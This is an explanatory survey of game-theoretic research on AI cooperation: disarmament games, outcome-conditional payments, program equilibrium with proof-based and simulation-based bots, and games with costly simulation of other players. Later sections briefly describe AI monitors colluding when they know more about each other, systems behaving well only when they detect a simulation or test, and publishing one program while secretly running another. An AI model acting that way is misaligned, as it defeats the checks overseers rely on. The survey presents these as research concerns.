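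Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, called Painful, which is bad for both players.

| | Defect | Cooperate | Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Painful** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is still best for each player whatever the other does, so without disarmament both get 1. If the row player gave up Defect and play started then, the column player would defect, the row player would answer with Painful, and both would get 0.5. The column player can do better by giving up Defect too, which leaves only Cooperate and Painful. Cooperate is then the better action for both, and each gets 3. Neither player gains by stopping early, since the row player would get 1 by refusing to begin and the column player would get 0.5 by refusing to follow.

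The Painful action makes this possible even though nobody ends up using it. After giving up Defect, the row player can still punish a column player who refuses to disarm. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who has given up Defect can only cooperate. The other player will then keep Defect and get 4, so neither is willing to give it up first.

In the general game, the player whose turn it is either removes some of its remaining actions or ends the disarmament, and once disarmament ends, the players play with the actions that are left. A player's security level is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. For a disarmament plan to work, it must end in a game where the intended outcome is an equilibrium, and at every earlier step the player about to move must have a security level no higher than the payoff it expects at the end. If one player departs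 from the plan, the other can immediately stop disarming and hold the first to its security level, so the first gains nothing by departing.

Checking a given plan is therefore quick, but finding one is hard. Deng and Conitzer proved that deciding whether disarmament can reach a particular outcome is NP-complete, even if the players may make only three removals between them. With two removals, the problem is easy. Their proof turns a known hard problem about networks into a disarmament game. One player has an action for every point in the network, and the other has an action for every link. After its first removal, the first player must still have the actions for at least one end of every link, or the other player can safely profit by stopping. But it must keep the actions for no more than half of the points, or it will be tempted to stop later. Disarming successfully therefore requires finding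 a set of points that meets both conditions, which is the original hard problem.

### Disarming a little at a time

The results are much better if players can restrict their mixed strategies, for example by lowering the highest probability with which they may defect. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player defects with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, the first player's expected payoff is 3 + *p* − 3*q*. Each player does best by defecting as often as its limit allows, but it gains three times as much from a reduction in the other's probability as it loses from an equal reduction in its own. Both therefore gain if they lower their limits together. Each gets 1 if both limits are 1 and gets 2 if both are 1/2, and the payoff approaches 3 as the limits approach 0.

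The player who takes the last step gets nothing in return and so will not take it. The other player can foresee this and will refuse the step before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step, so neither player disarms. Deng and Conitzer solve this by adding a small probability after every step that disarmament ends and the game begins, so that no player knows that its current step is the last.

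The steps must also be small enough. Suppose the chance of ending after each step is tiny, so a player who keeps to the plan can expect almost 3. If the first player cut its limit from 1 to 1/4, the other could stop at once and defect for 3 + 1 − 3/4 = 3.25. If the first player cut its limit to 1/2 instead, stopping would give the other only 2.5, so the other would continue. If each player halves its limit at every step, the plan works as long as the chance of ending after each step is at most 1/3.

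Deng and Conitzer proved a folk theorem for this kind of disarmament. If some pair of mixed strategies gives each player a payoff above its security level, there is an equilibrium in which both players disarm gradually and get at least those payoffs. Unlike the folk theorem for repeated games, this one applies to players who meet only once. The theorem assumes a process that can go on forever, but the players can come close to the same result in a reasonable number of steps.

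It is easier to see how a player could give up an action than how they could limit its probability. They could do the latter by tying the action to a random event. If 30% of days are cloudy, a player who cannot attack on cloudy days can attack with a probability of at most 70%. Conitzer and Oesterheld think that AI agents could limit probabilities more naturally, by taking turns to commit to lines of code that rule out certain mixed strategies.

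Countries give up weapons rather than abstract strategies, so *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) lets players remove resources, each of which may be part of many strategies. In its example, both players have two weapons, *x* and *y*. Using either weapon lowers the other player's payoff by 2. Using *x* also raises the user's own payoff by 1, while using *y* leaves it unchanged. Without disarmament, the best equilibrium is for both to use only *x*, for −1 each. They can get to 0 each if player 1 gives up *x*, player 2 then gives up both weapons, and player 1 then gives up *y*. Player 1 keeps *y* until the end as a deterrent, and the threat to use it is believable because using it does not lower player 1's own payoff.

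Finding such a schedule is again NP-complete in general. If the players can give up their weapons a fraction at a time, a folk theorem holds for any number of players, even if they may rely only on threats they would be willing to carry out.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that each player can see that the other has disarmed before taking its own next step, and that nobody can rearm. Deng and Conitzer left imperfect observation and rearmament to later research. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody disarms. They thought players would probably choose a better equilibrium if they could find one, but the theorems do not show this.

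### Promising to pay

Players can also commit to payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the leader could promise to cooperate and to pay the follower 1 for cooperating too. The follower would then get 4 whether it cooperated or defected. If it chose to cooperate, the leader would get 2, and both would be better off than if they had both defected.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, studied leaders who commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. They assume that a follower with several equally good replies picks the one that is best for the leader, because the leader could otherwise pay slightly more to break the tie. In the game below, the leader chooses the column and the follower chooses the row, with the leader's payoff listed first.

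| | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the leader plays Bottom and gets 0, and the follower plays Middle and gets 2. To get the follower to play Left, the leader can commit to playing Top with probability 1/3 and Bottom with probability 2/3, and promise to pay 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three of the follower's actions are then worth 2/3 to it, and it plays Left. The leader gets −1 a third of the time and 2 − 1 = 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1/3. The leader needs both kinds of commitment to get more than 0, because the payment makes Left as attractive as Right and the chance of Top makes Middle less attractive.

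This commitment helps the leader at the follower's expense. The follower's payoff falls from 2 to 2/3, and the players' total falls from 2 to 1. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader can do better than the offer described above by committing to defect and to pay the follower 1 for cooperating. The follower then gets 1 whatever it does, the same as under mutual defection, and the leader gets 4 − 1 = 3. Being able to make binding promises therefore does not guarantee a fair outcome, or even one that both players prefer to the default.

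When two players know each other's payoffs, an algorithm can find the leader's best combination of strategy and payments in polynomial time. With two followers, who then play a game between themselves, the problem is NP-hard, even if the leader has only one action and so chooses only the payments. If the leader can also send each follower a private recommendation, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of followers.

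When the follower's payoffs are private information, the leader's problem is NP-hard under a standard assumption, even with one follower and one leader action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the leader is like a shop that must price several items without knowing which of them a customer wants. If the leader offers a larger payment, it wins over more kinds of follower but overpays those who would have accepted less.

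### Which agreement would the players accept?

The folk theorems for disarmament show that good outcomes are possible in equilibrium. Other researchers have proved a similar theorem for promises that depend on each other, such as those made by programs that read each other's code. Each theorem allows a range of outcomes without determining which one will occur.

In Chicken, a player can guarantee itself 1 by swerving, and the two players' payoffs can total at most 6. The folk theorem for mixed strategies therefore covers every split of the 6 that gives each player more than 1. One player could get 4.9 and the other 1.1, or the reverse, or both could get 3. A mediator could propose any of these splits, and the players could bind themselves to it.

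Their willingness to do so depends on what each expects to happen otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe this as a general limit of folk theorems, because the players may need to agree on how they would play by default before they can agree on what counts as an improvement. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, each will demand at least 5, for a total of at least 10, but there are only 6 to share.

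## Can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma might like to promise "I will cooperate if you will". If the other player makes the same promise, each promise depends on the other, and it is unclear what the two have committed themselves to do. Program games give such promises an exact meaning. A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and has four steps:

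1. Each player submits a computer program.
2. Each program receives the text of the other players' programs, along with its own.
3. Each program runs and outputs an action in the original game.
4. The players receive the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions.

The players make all their strategic choices in step 1, so a program game is a normal-form game in which the actions are programs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Conitzer and Oesterheld see this as the main advantage of the approach, because theorists can study the people who submit the programs without a theory of how a program should reason about another program that is reasoning about it. Some programs never finish running, so theorists either exclude them or treat them as having chosen a default action such as Defect.

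### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the text of its opponent's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein used it in 1998, and Moshe Tennenholtz used it in the 2004 paper that introduced the term "program equilibrium".

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 switches to any other program, the texts differ, so player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 0 if its new program cooperates and 1 if it defects, both less than 3. The same holds for player 2, so the two programs form an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once. Player 1 would still gain by defecting if it could do so without changing its program's text, but player 2's program reads that text before it acts.

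Tennenholtz extended this idea to a folk theorem. A combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by choosing their strategies independently, at random if they like, and each player gets at least the payoff to which the others could hold it down. For example, both players could submit the same program, which defects with probability 1/4 as player 1, always cooperates as player 2, and defects in either role if the other program's text differs from its own. Player 1 then expects 3.25 and player 2 expects 2.25, the same averages as in the four-round cycle of the repeated game. Player 2 would get at most 1 by submitting anything else.

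Tennenholtz's theorem covers only average payoffs that players can produce by randomizing independently. In Bach or Stravinsky, a fair coin flip between the concerts works only if both players see the same coin. No pair of independent random choices produces the same average payoffs, so the theorem does not cover them.

Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a related commitment folk theorem in 2010. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains that Kalai's group mainly had human institutions in mind, such as firms that compete on price or parties to a contract. Each player picks a commitment device that responds to the other's device. Players may pick a device at random, but the devices do not randomise, whereas Tennenholtz's programs can randomise while they run. Kalai's players may also choose whether to let others see their device.

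The copy-checking program cooperates only if both players submit exactly the same text. If one of them adds a comment to the code, or writes it in a different programming language, the two programs defect against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that two charitable funds would probably have different code, since each fund's program has to handle its own causes. A designer could add a list of approved texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance, and the program would still defect against a harmless program that nobody had thought of.

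### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program would respond to its opponent's behavior, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one such program, called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the formal system it uses proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

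Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither is told to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens. All of them got it wrong at first, as did Critch.

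The two copies do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that, for a statement P, a formal system can prove the claim "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself.

To apply the theorem, let P be the statement "both copies cooperate". If P has a proof, each copy can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The formal system can prove this implication from the text of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Each copy therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. Neither copy has to wait for the other's search to finish, because the proof is about the programs' text and exists whether or not either copy has found it.

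Löb's theorem has a short proof. It assumes that if P has a proof, then P is true. Logicians can build a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove both S and the fact that S has a proof, which together give a proof of P. By the assumption, P is then true. So if S has a proof, P is true. This is what S means, so the system has proved S. It can now also prove that S has a proof, and P follows.

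Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the two programs' instructions. They cooperate because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation and defects by default. Critch and his co-authors compare FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), with its mirror image, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if they can search long enough, even though CUPOD looks more generous because it cooperates by default. The argument is the same with the actions swapped, since a proof that both defect would now make both defect.

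No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so no real program can implement a FairBot with no limit on its search. Critch solved this by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a given length. Two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if their code or limits differ. They could search by checking every possible text in alphabetical order, but this would be hopelessly slow. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for practical tools that search more efficiently.

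FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 3 when it could have defected and got 4. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator. Its second check needs a slightly stronger formal system than its first. Proving that an opponent such as FairBot would defect requires proving that the opponent's search for a proof fails, and a formal system cannot do this without assuming its own consistency.

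### Cooperating by simulation

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find in practice, even if anyone can run the network. A program could instead run its opponent's program to see what it does, but if both programs start this way, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple solution, a program he calls ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would act against it and copies that action.

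Suppose two copies meet and ε is 1%. The first copy probably runs the second, which probably runs the first, and so on. At every level there is a 1% chance that the program cooperates without running anything, which ends the chain. The chance that the chain is longer than *n* levels is 0.99ⁿ. For 1,000 levels this is about 1 in 23,000, and it approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average chain contains 100 programs, counting the first. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both players' programs always cooperate.

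Now suppose one player submits a program that always defects. The grounded program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector gets 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an average of

4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

At 1% this is 1.03, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating. Always defecting gains nothing as long as 1 + 3ε is at most 3, or ε is at most 2/3. The same bound holds for defecting only some of the time. If a program defects with probability *q*, the grounded program defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*. The deviating player then gets 3 + *q* − 3(1 − ε)*q*, or 3 − (2 − 3ε)*q*, which is at most 3 when ε is at most 2/3. The grounded program does lose some payoff by cooperating with a pure defector 1% of the time. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer.

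Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program, the simulated game takes the place of the previous round. He also shows how to turn strategies of this kind for other repeated two-player games into programs that play those games only once.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines what happens when two designers choose different types of robust program. The grounded program has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally and otherwise cooperates if FairBot does. The formal system can prove this, so a proof that the grounded program cooperates would again be self-fulfilling, and by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate. Mutual cooperation also results from every other pairing of the grounded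 program, FairBot, a close variant of FairBot, and a version of PrudentBot that tolerates the small chance of unconditional cooperation. None of them cooperates with the copy-checking program.

### Three or more players

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked how much of Tennenholtz's folk theorem still holds if programs can run each other but not compare their texts. With three or more players, Oesterheld's program may never stop. If each of three programs simulates both others with probability 99%, it starts nearly two new programs on average, each of which starts nearly two more, so the process has only about a 1% chance of ever stopping.

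Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough in some games, such as a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where a defection by anyone can lead everyone to defect. It fails when players have to punish a particular culprit. In one of the paper's examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can fine either of them 3 and give it to the other. A defector gains 5, but loses 3 if the other player defects in response and another 3 if player 1 fines it, so only the two punishments together are enough. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it may not know whom to fine, because player 2 may have defected only after simulating player 3 and seeing it defect.

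Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program work out its place in an imaginary repeated game. A program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, the count is the number of earlier rounds, and the program simulates every player in each of them. It gives the simulated programs the same list with some of the first numbers removed, so they reach the small number sooner. Every simulation therefore takes place in an earlier round than the one that started it, and the process must end. The simulations give the program the whole history, including who defected first. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, just as players in a repeated game do not know which round will be the last.

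If all the programs share one list of random numbers, they agree on which round it is, and a full folk theorem holds for any number of players. The programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold it down to. They can use the shared numbers as a common coin, so this theorem does cover the coin flip in Bach or Stravinsky. For small ε, the programs repeat the same simulations so often that the expected running time is infinite. If they store and reuse earlier results, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

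Without shared numbers, simulation cannot achieve as much. In another example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the two lowest-numbered defectors take 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number so far down its list that it stays the same in every simulation. Each of the other two pirates then sees it defect either in every simulated round, with probability 3/4, or in none. Because they have their own lists, what they see is independent of what pirate 1 actually does. If they respond to defections by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise it averages 13, so its expected payoff is 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate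 1 gets 14 three quarters of the time, which alone contributes 10.5 to its expected payoff. In both cases, it does better than the 10 it gets by cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation alone cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Programs that compare texts can, according to Tennenholtz's theorem. But simulation is enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. For these games, the folk theorem holds for strictly better payoffs even when simulation-based programs have no shared randomness. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one such game, since defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and takes 3 from the other's.

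Sometimes a simpler program does better than the general method. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. The general method cannot sustain the fair outcome, in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4, without shared random numbers. But player 2 can submit a program that always returns $4, and player 1 can submit one that simulates player 2's program and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. One simulation is not enough, because if player 2 kept all $6 a quarter of the time, player 1 would send the money three quarters of the time and player 2 would average $2.25, more than the $2 it gets by always returning $4. If player 1 runs two simulations and requires both to return $4, player 2 averages only about $1.69, and keeping the $6 at any other rate is not profitable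 either. Researchers do not yet know exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

### Checking the proofs by computer

Work on proof-based programs has relied on self-referential arguments that are easy to get wrong. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (November 2026) made this work more rigorous by using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Earlier results assumed that the programs' formal system met certain efficiency conditions. Duclaux and colleagues specified one system in full and proved the properties they needed. AI agents wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, working from definitions and statements that the researchers had designed.

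They also settled an open problem by showing that when DUPOC meets CUPOD and both have the same limit on the length of proofs, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's text turns it into CUPOD, and vice versa. In their formal system, the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. So if DUPOC cooperates with CUPOD, CUPOD must defect against DUPOC, and if DUPOC defects, CUPOD must cooperate. The first case is impossible because DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

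The formalisation also exposed a mistake. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and had stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once its search limit is high enough. If the program proves that it will defect, then "I cooperate" is false, which makes the quoted statement true and leads the program to defect.

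Nine of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in the study remain unresolved. In these pairings, a program may need to prove that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows how long such proofs have to be.

### How often does cooperation win?

Duclaux and colleagues then asked which programs players would submit if they had to choose from a fixed list of eight, including DUPOC, CUPOD, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma above with 1 subtracted from every payoff, which makes no strategic difference. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can construct all the others. In 16 of these, both players always cooperate. In four they always defect, and in the remaining one they both cooperate with probability 11/18.

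These numbers are weak evidence of how common cooperation is, because the 16 cooperative equilibria are just every pairing of four strategies, and the four equilibria with mutual defection are every pairing of two. A better test is which equilibrium players end up in. The researchers simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When the researchers added two programs, each built to defect against one particular program on the list, 97.5% still did. DUPOC was the only program that both players used in every fully cooperative equilibrium of the original list, so these results may depend heavily on including it.

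The same study covered programs with only partial information about their opponent. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperates if it is likely enough to be facing a program it would cooperate with if it could identify it. The researchers measured transparency on a scale from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it is told exactly which program it faces.

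Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence and the information described opponents' behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14 to cooperate, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on which programs were included and how the researchers blurred the information. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned that AI systems meant to check each other could collude more easily the more they know about one another.

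### Would this work with real AI systems?

Modern AI systems are not short programs that another program can read and understand, which is a serious problem for proof-based cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their programs and language models. Simulation is less demanding because a program only has to run its opponent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that people write and language models carry out. Simulation also doesn't have to take a hundred runs. If ε is 1/2, a chain contains only two programs on average, and someone who always defects still gets only 2.5 instead of 3. However, agents may have to pay for each simulation, which changes the game again.

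A bigger difficulty is that the simulated system must behave as it would in the real game. This is automatic in the theory because a program receives the same kind of input in both cases. But a real system might notice small differences, cooperate when it suspects a simulation, and defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that if a system can recognise the test cases, its good behaviour on them shows little about what it will do elsewhere.

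Players also need to know that the program they read is the one that will run. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, and players do not randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. A player can make such a replacement if it can publish one program and secretly run another.

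Verification does not have to be perfect, though. Suppose both players have published the copy-checking program, and a secret substitution is detected with probability *v* before the other program acts. A player who secretly substitutes a defecting program then gets 1 with probability *v* and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 3*v* on average. If *v* is at least 1/3, this is no more than the 3 the player would get by cooperating, so the player gains nothing on average from the substitution. A greater temptation to defect would require more reliable checks.

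Even if designers can verify each other's code, someone still has to come up with a cooperative program. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that program equilibrium assumes rational designers and leaves open how an agent could learn to cooperate. They would like to see a learning system discover on its own that it can use something like the grounded program. Standard learning methods settled on defection in early experiments, which is a reason for doubt, but those experiments involved repeated games where agents could not read each other's code. The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues are more encouraging, although the simulated populations only had to select from a list that already included DUPOC.

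## What changes when an agent can simulate another, or measure how similar it is?

In a program game, every program can read the others' code at no cost. In practice, perhaps only one player can inspect the other, and doing so may be costly. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this case. One player, the simulator, can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to run the other player's program and learn which action it will take. The simulator then plays its best reply to that action.

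### Paying to check before trusting

Conitzer and Oesterheld introduce the idea with the trust game, a standard game in experimental economics. Player 1 has $10 and can give it to player 2, which triples it to $30. Player 2 can then send some of the money back. For simplicity, suppose player 2 either returns $15 or keeps everything. The table shows what each player gains compared with no trade.

| | Return $15 | Keep all |
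|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 5, 15 | −10, 30 |
| **Don't give** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once player 2 has the money, it gets 30 by keeping it all and only 15 by returning half. If it cares only about money, it keeps everything. Player 1 can foresee this, so it gives nothing, and both miss a trade that would have benefited them.

Now suppose that player 1 can simulate player 2 for $1. If player 1 always did this, player 2 would always return the money, and player 1 could then save the dollar by giving without simulating. But if player 1 never simulated, player 2 would keep everything. So in equilibrium both players randomize, player 1 over whether to simulate and player 2 over whether to return the money.

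Let *q* be the probability that player 2 keeps the money. If player 1 gives without simulating, it expects 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*. If it simulates, it gives only when player 2 will return the money, so it expects 5(1 − *q*) − 1 = 4 − 5*q*. These are equal at *q* = 1/10. Player 2 gets 15 by returning the money, whether or not player 1 simulates. By keeping the money, it gets 30 if player 1 gives without simulating and nothing if player 1 simulates. Keeping and returning the money are equally good for player 2 when player 1 simulates half the time.

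In this equilibrium, player 2 returns the money 90% of the time. Player 1 gains $3.50 on average and player 2 gains $15. The old equilibrium also remains. If player 2 would keep the money at least 80% of the time, player 1 does best by neither simulating nor giving, and player 2 has no reason to change because it never receives anything.

Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which Alice considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000. If the assistant is honest, Alice and the company share a profit of $50,000. If it isn't, the company takes all $150,000. When simulating the assistant costs $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which Alice simulates it five times out of six and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

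### What happens as simulation gets cheaper

In the $10 game, player 1 simulates half the time at any positive cost below about $3.33. That rate makes player 2 indifferent about whether to keep the money, and it does not depend on the cost because player 2 does not pay it. Cheaper simulation makes player 2 more honest. At a cost of *c* dollars, player 2 keeps the money with probability *c*/10, and player 1 gains 5 − 1.5*c* dollars on average. Above about $3.33, player 1 would lose money on average, so there is no trade.

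Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. As the cost of simulating changes, the simulator can keep the same strategy while the other player's probabilities change linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibria change abruptly. They also showed that if the simulator simulates only some of the time, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. In the $10 game, player 1 has a *c*/10 chance of saving $10 by simulating, so simulating is worth *c*.

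If someone pays the simulator to simulate, it always does so. The simulated player then becomes the leader in a Stackelberg game, except that it can commit only to a single action, not a mixed strategy. If simulation is expensive enough, the simulator never uses it and the original game is unchanged.

Adding low-cost simulation can make a game much easier to solve. If the payoffs have no ties or other special relationships, and the cost is positive but low enough, each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium. An algorithm can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table, whereas finding even one equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is PPAD-complete. But games with specially chosen payoffs can be as hard to solve with simulation as without it. It is also hard in general to tell whether simulation helps. Deciding whether it adds an equilibrium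 that is at least as good for both players as every old one is co-NP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

### When simulation does harm

Simulation helps both players when the only obstacle to a better outcome is lack of trust in the simulated player. Suppose player 1 can simulate player 2, and both would be strictly better off than in any existing equilibrium if player 2 could commit to an action. Suppose also that whenever player 1 has several best replies, player 2 doesn't care which one player 1 picks. Kovařík and colleagues proved that if simulating reduces player 1's payoff by a small enough amount, the game gains an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to all the old ones.

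In other games, the ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it. In the game below, player 1 chooses the row and can simulate player 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 does better with Left whatever player 1 does, so player 1 plays Down and gets 2. If player 1 always simulates, player 2 knows that player 1 will respond to Left with Down, giving player 2 a payoff of 1, and to Right with Up, giving player 2 a payoff of 2. Player 2 therefore chooses Right, and player 1 gets only 1. This outcome is a second equilibrium when simulation is free, and the only equilibrium when someone subsidises simulation.

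The same thing happens in Chicken. If one driver is sure to simulate the other and learn what they will do, the simulated driver dares, because the first driver will then have to swerve. Being simulated gives a driver the same advantage as throwing the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never benefit the simulated player. Simulation can also hurt both players if one of them needs to keep a secret. In one of the paper's examples, two people can start a business worth 100 to each. Player 2 then sets a four-letter password to protect their own savings. Player 1 would not risk guessing it, because a wrong guess means jail. But if player 1 could cheaply simulate player 2's choice of password, player 1 would steal the money, so player 2 would refuse to start the business. In some games, the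 players do best if simulation is neither free nor too expensive to use, because never simulating would be unfair to one player and always simulating would be unfair to the other.

These results assume that the simulation always predicts the simulated agent's exact action, including the outcome of any random choice, and that the agent cannot detect the simulation, or at least cannot react to it. They also assume that the simulator runs the same program it will later face, and that it always gives its best reply to what it sees, even if it would like to punish the other player.

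### If the simulated agent can randomise

An agent that can randomise unpredictably violates the last of these assumptions. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) let the simulator learn only the probabilities with which a program chooses its actions. This change removes the benefit of simulation in the trust game.

Suppose that player 2 in the $10 game submits a program that always returns the money. Player 2 could instead submit one that returns it only 99% of the time, and a player 1 who simulated this program would still give. Player 2 can keep lowering the probability until it reaches 2/3, where player 1's expected gain from giving is 5 × 2/3 − 10 × 1/3 = 0. The cost of the simulation does not stop player 2 sooner, because player 1 has already paid it by the time it decides whether to give. Player 1 can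 foresee that simulating will never earn back its cost, so it does not simulate. Player 2 then has no reason to return anything, and there is again no trade.

Kovařík and colleagues generalized this result, proving that simulation cannot add an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the other's move before choosing its own. They assume that the simulated player never picks a reply when another would be better for both.

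Simulation can help again if player 1 has a good alternative to full trust. In the paper's example, Alice decides whether to trust Bob's robot with her money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |

The robot cannot tell whether Alice trusts it fully or partially. If Bob lowers the robot's probability of cooperating below about 88%, Alice will switch from full to partial trust after simulating it, which is much worse for Bob. He therefore stops there, and Alice expects a profit of about $5,900 before paying for the simulation.

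In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88% robot but sometimes submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially. If a simulation costs $2,000, Bob submits the defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. On average, she makes about $3,400 and he makes about $17,200.

Simulation can also help when players must coordinate as well as trust each other. In games where a player needs privacy, unpredictable randomness can even be an advantage. If player 2 in the business example picks its password at random, a simulation reveals only that every password is equally likely. As in the earlier paper, there is no easy general test, because deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard.

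### Watching a simulation together

Both of these papers let only one player simulate the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the players instead watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act.

A single simulation is not enough to make agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents first watch simulated copies of themselves play the game, and the copies see no simulation themselves. The real agents know they are real because they have seen a simulation. Neither can still influence the other's choice, so both defect, even if their copies cooperated.

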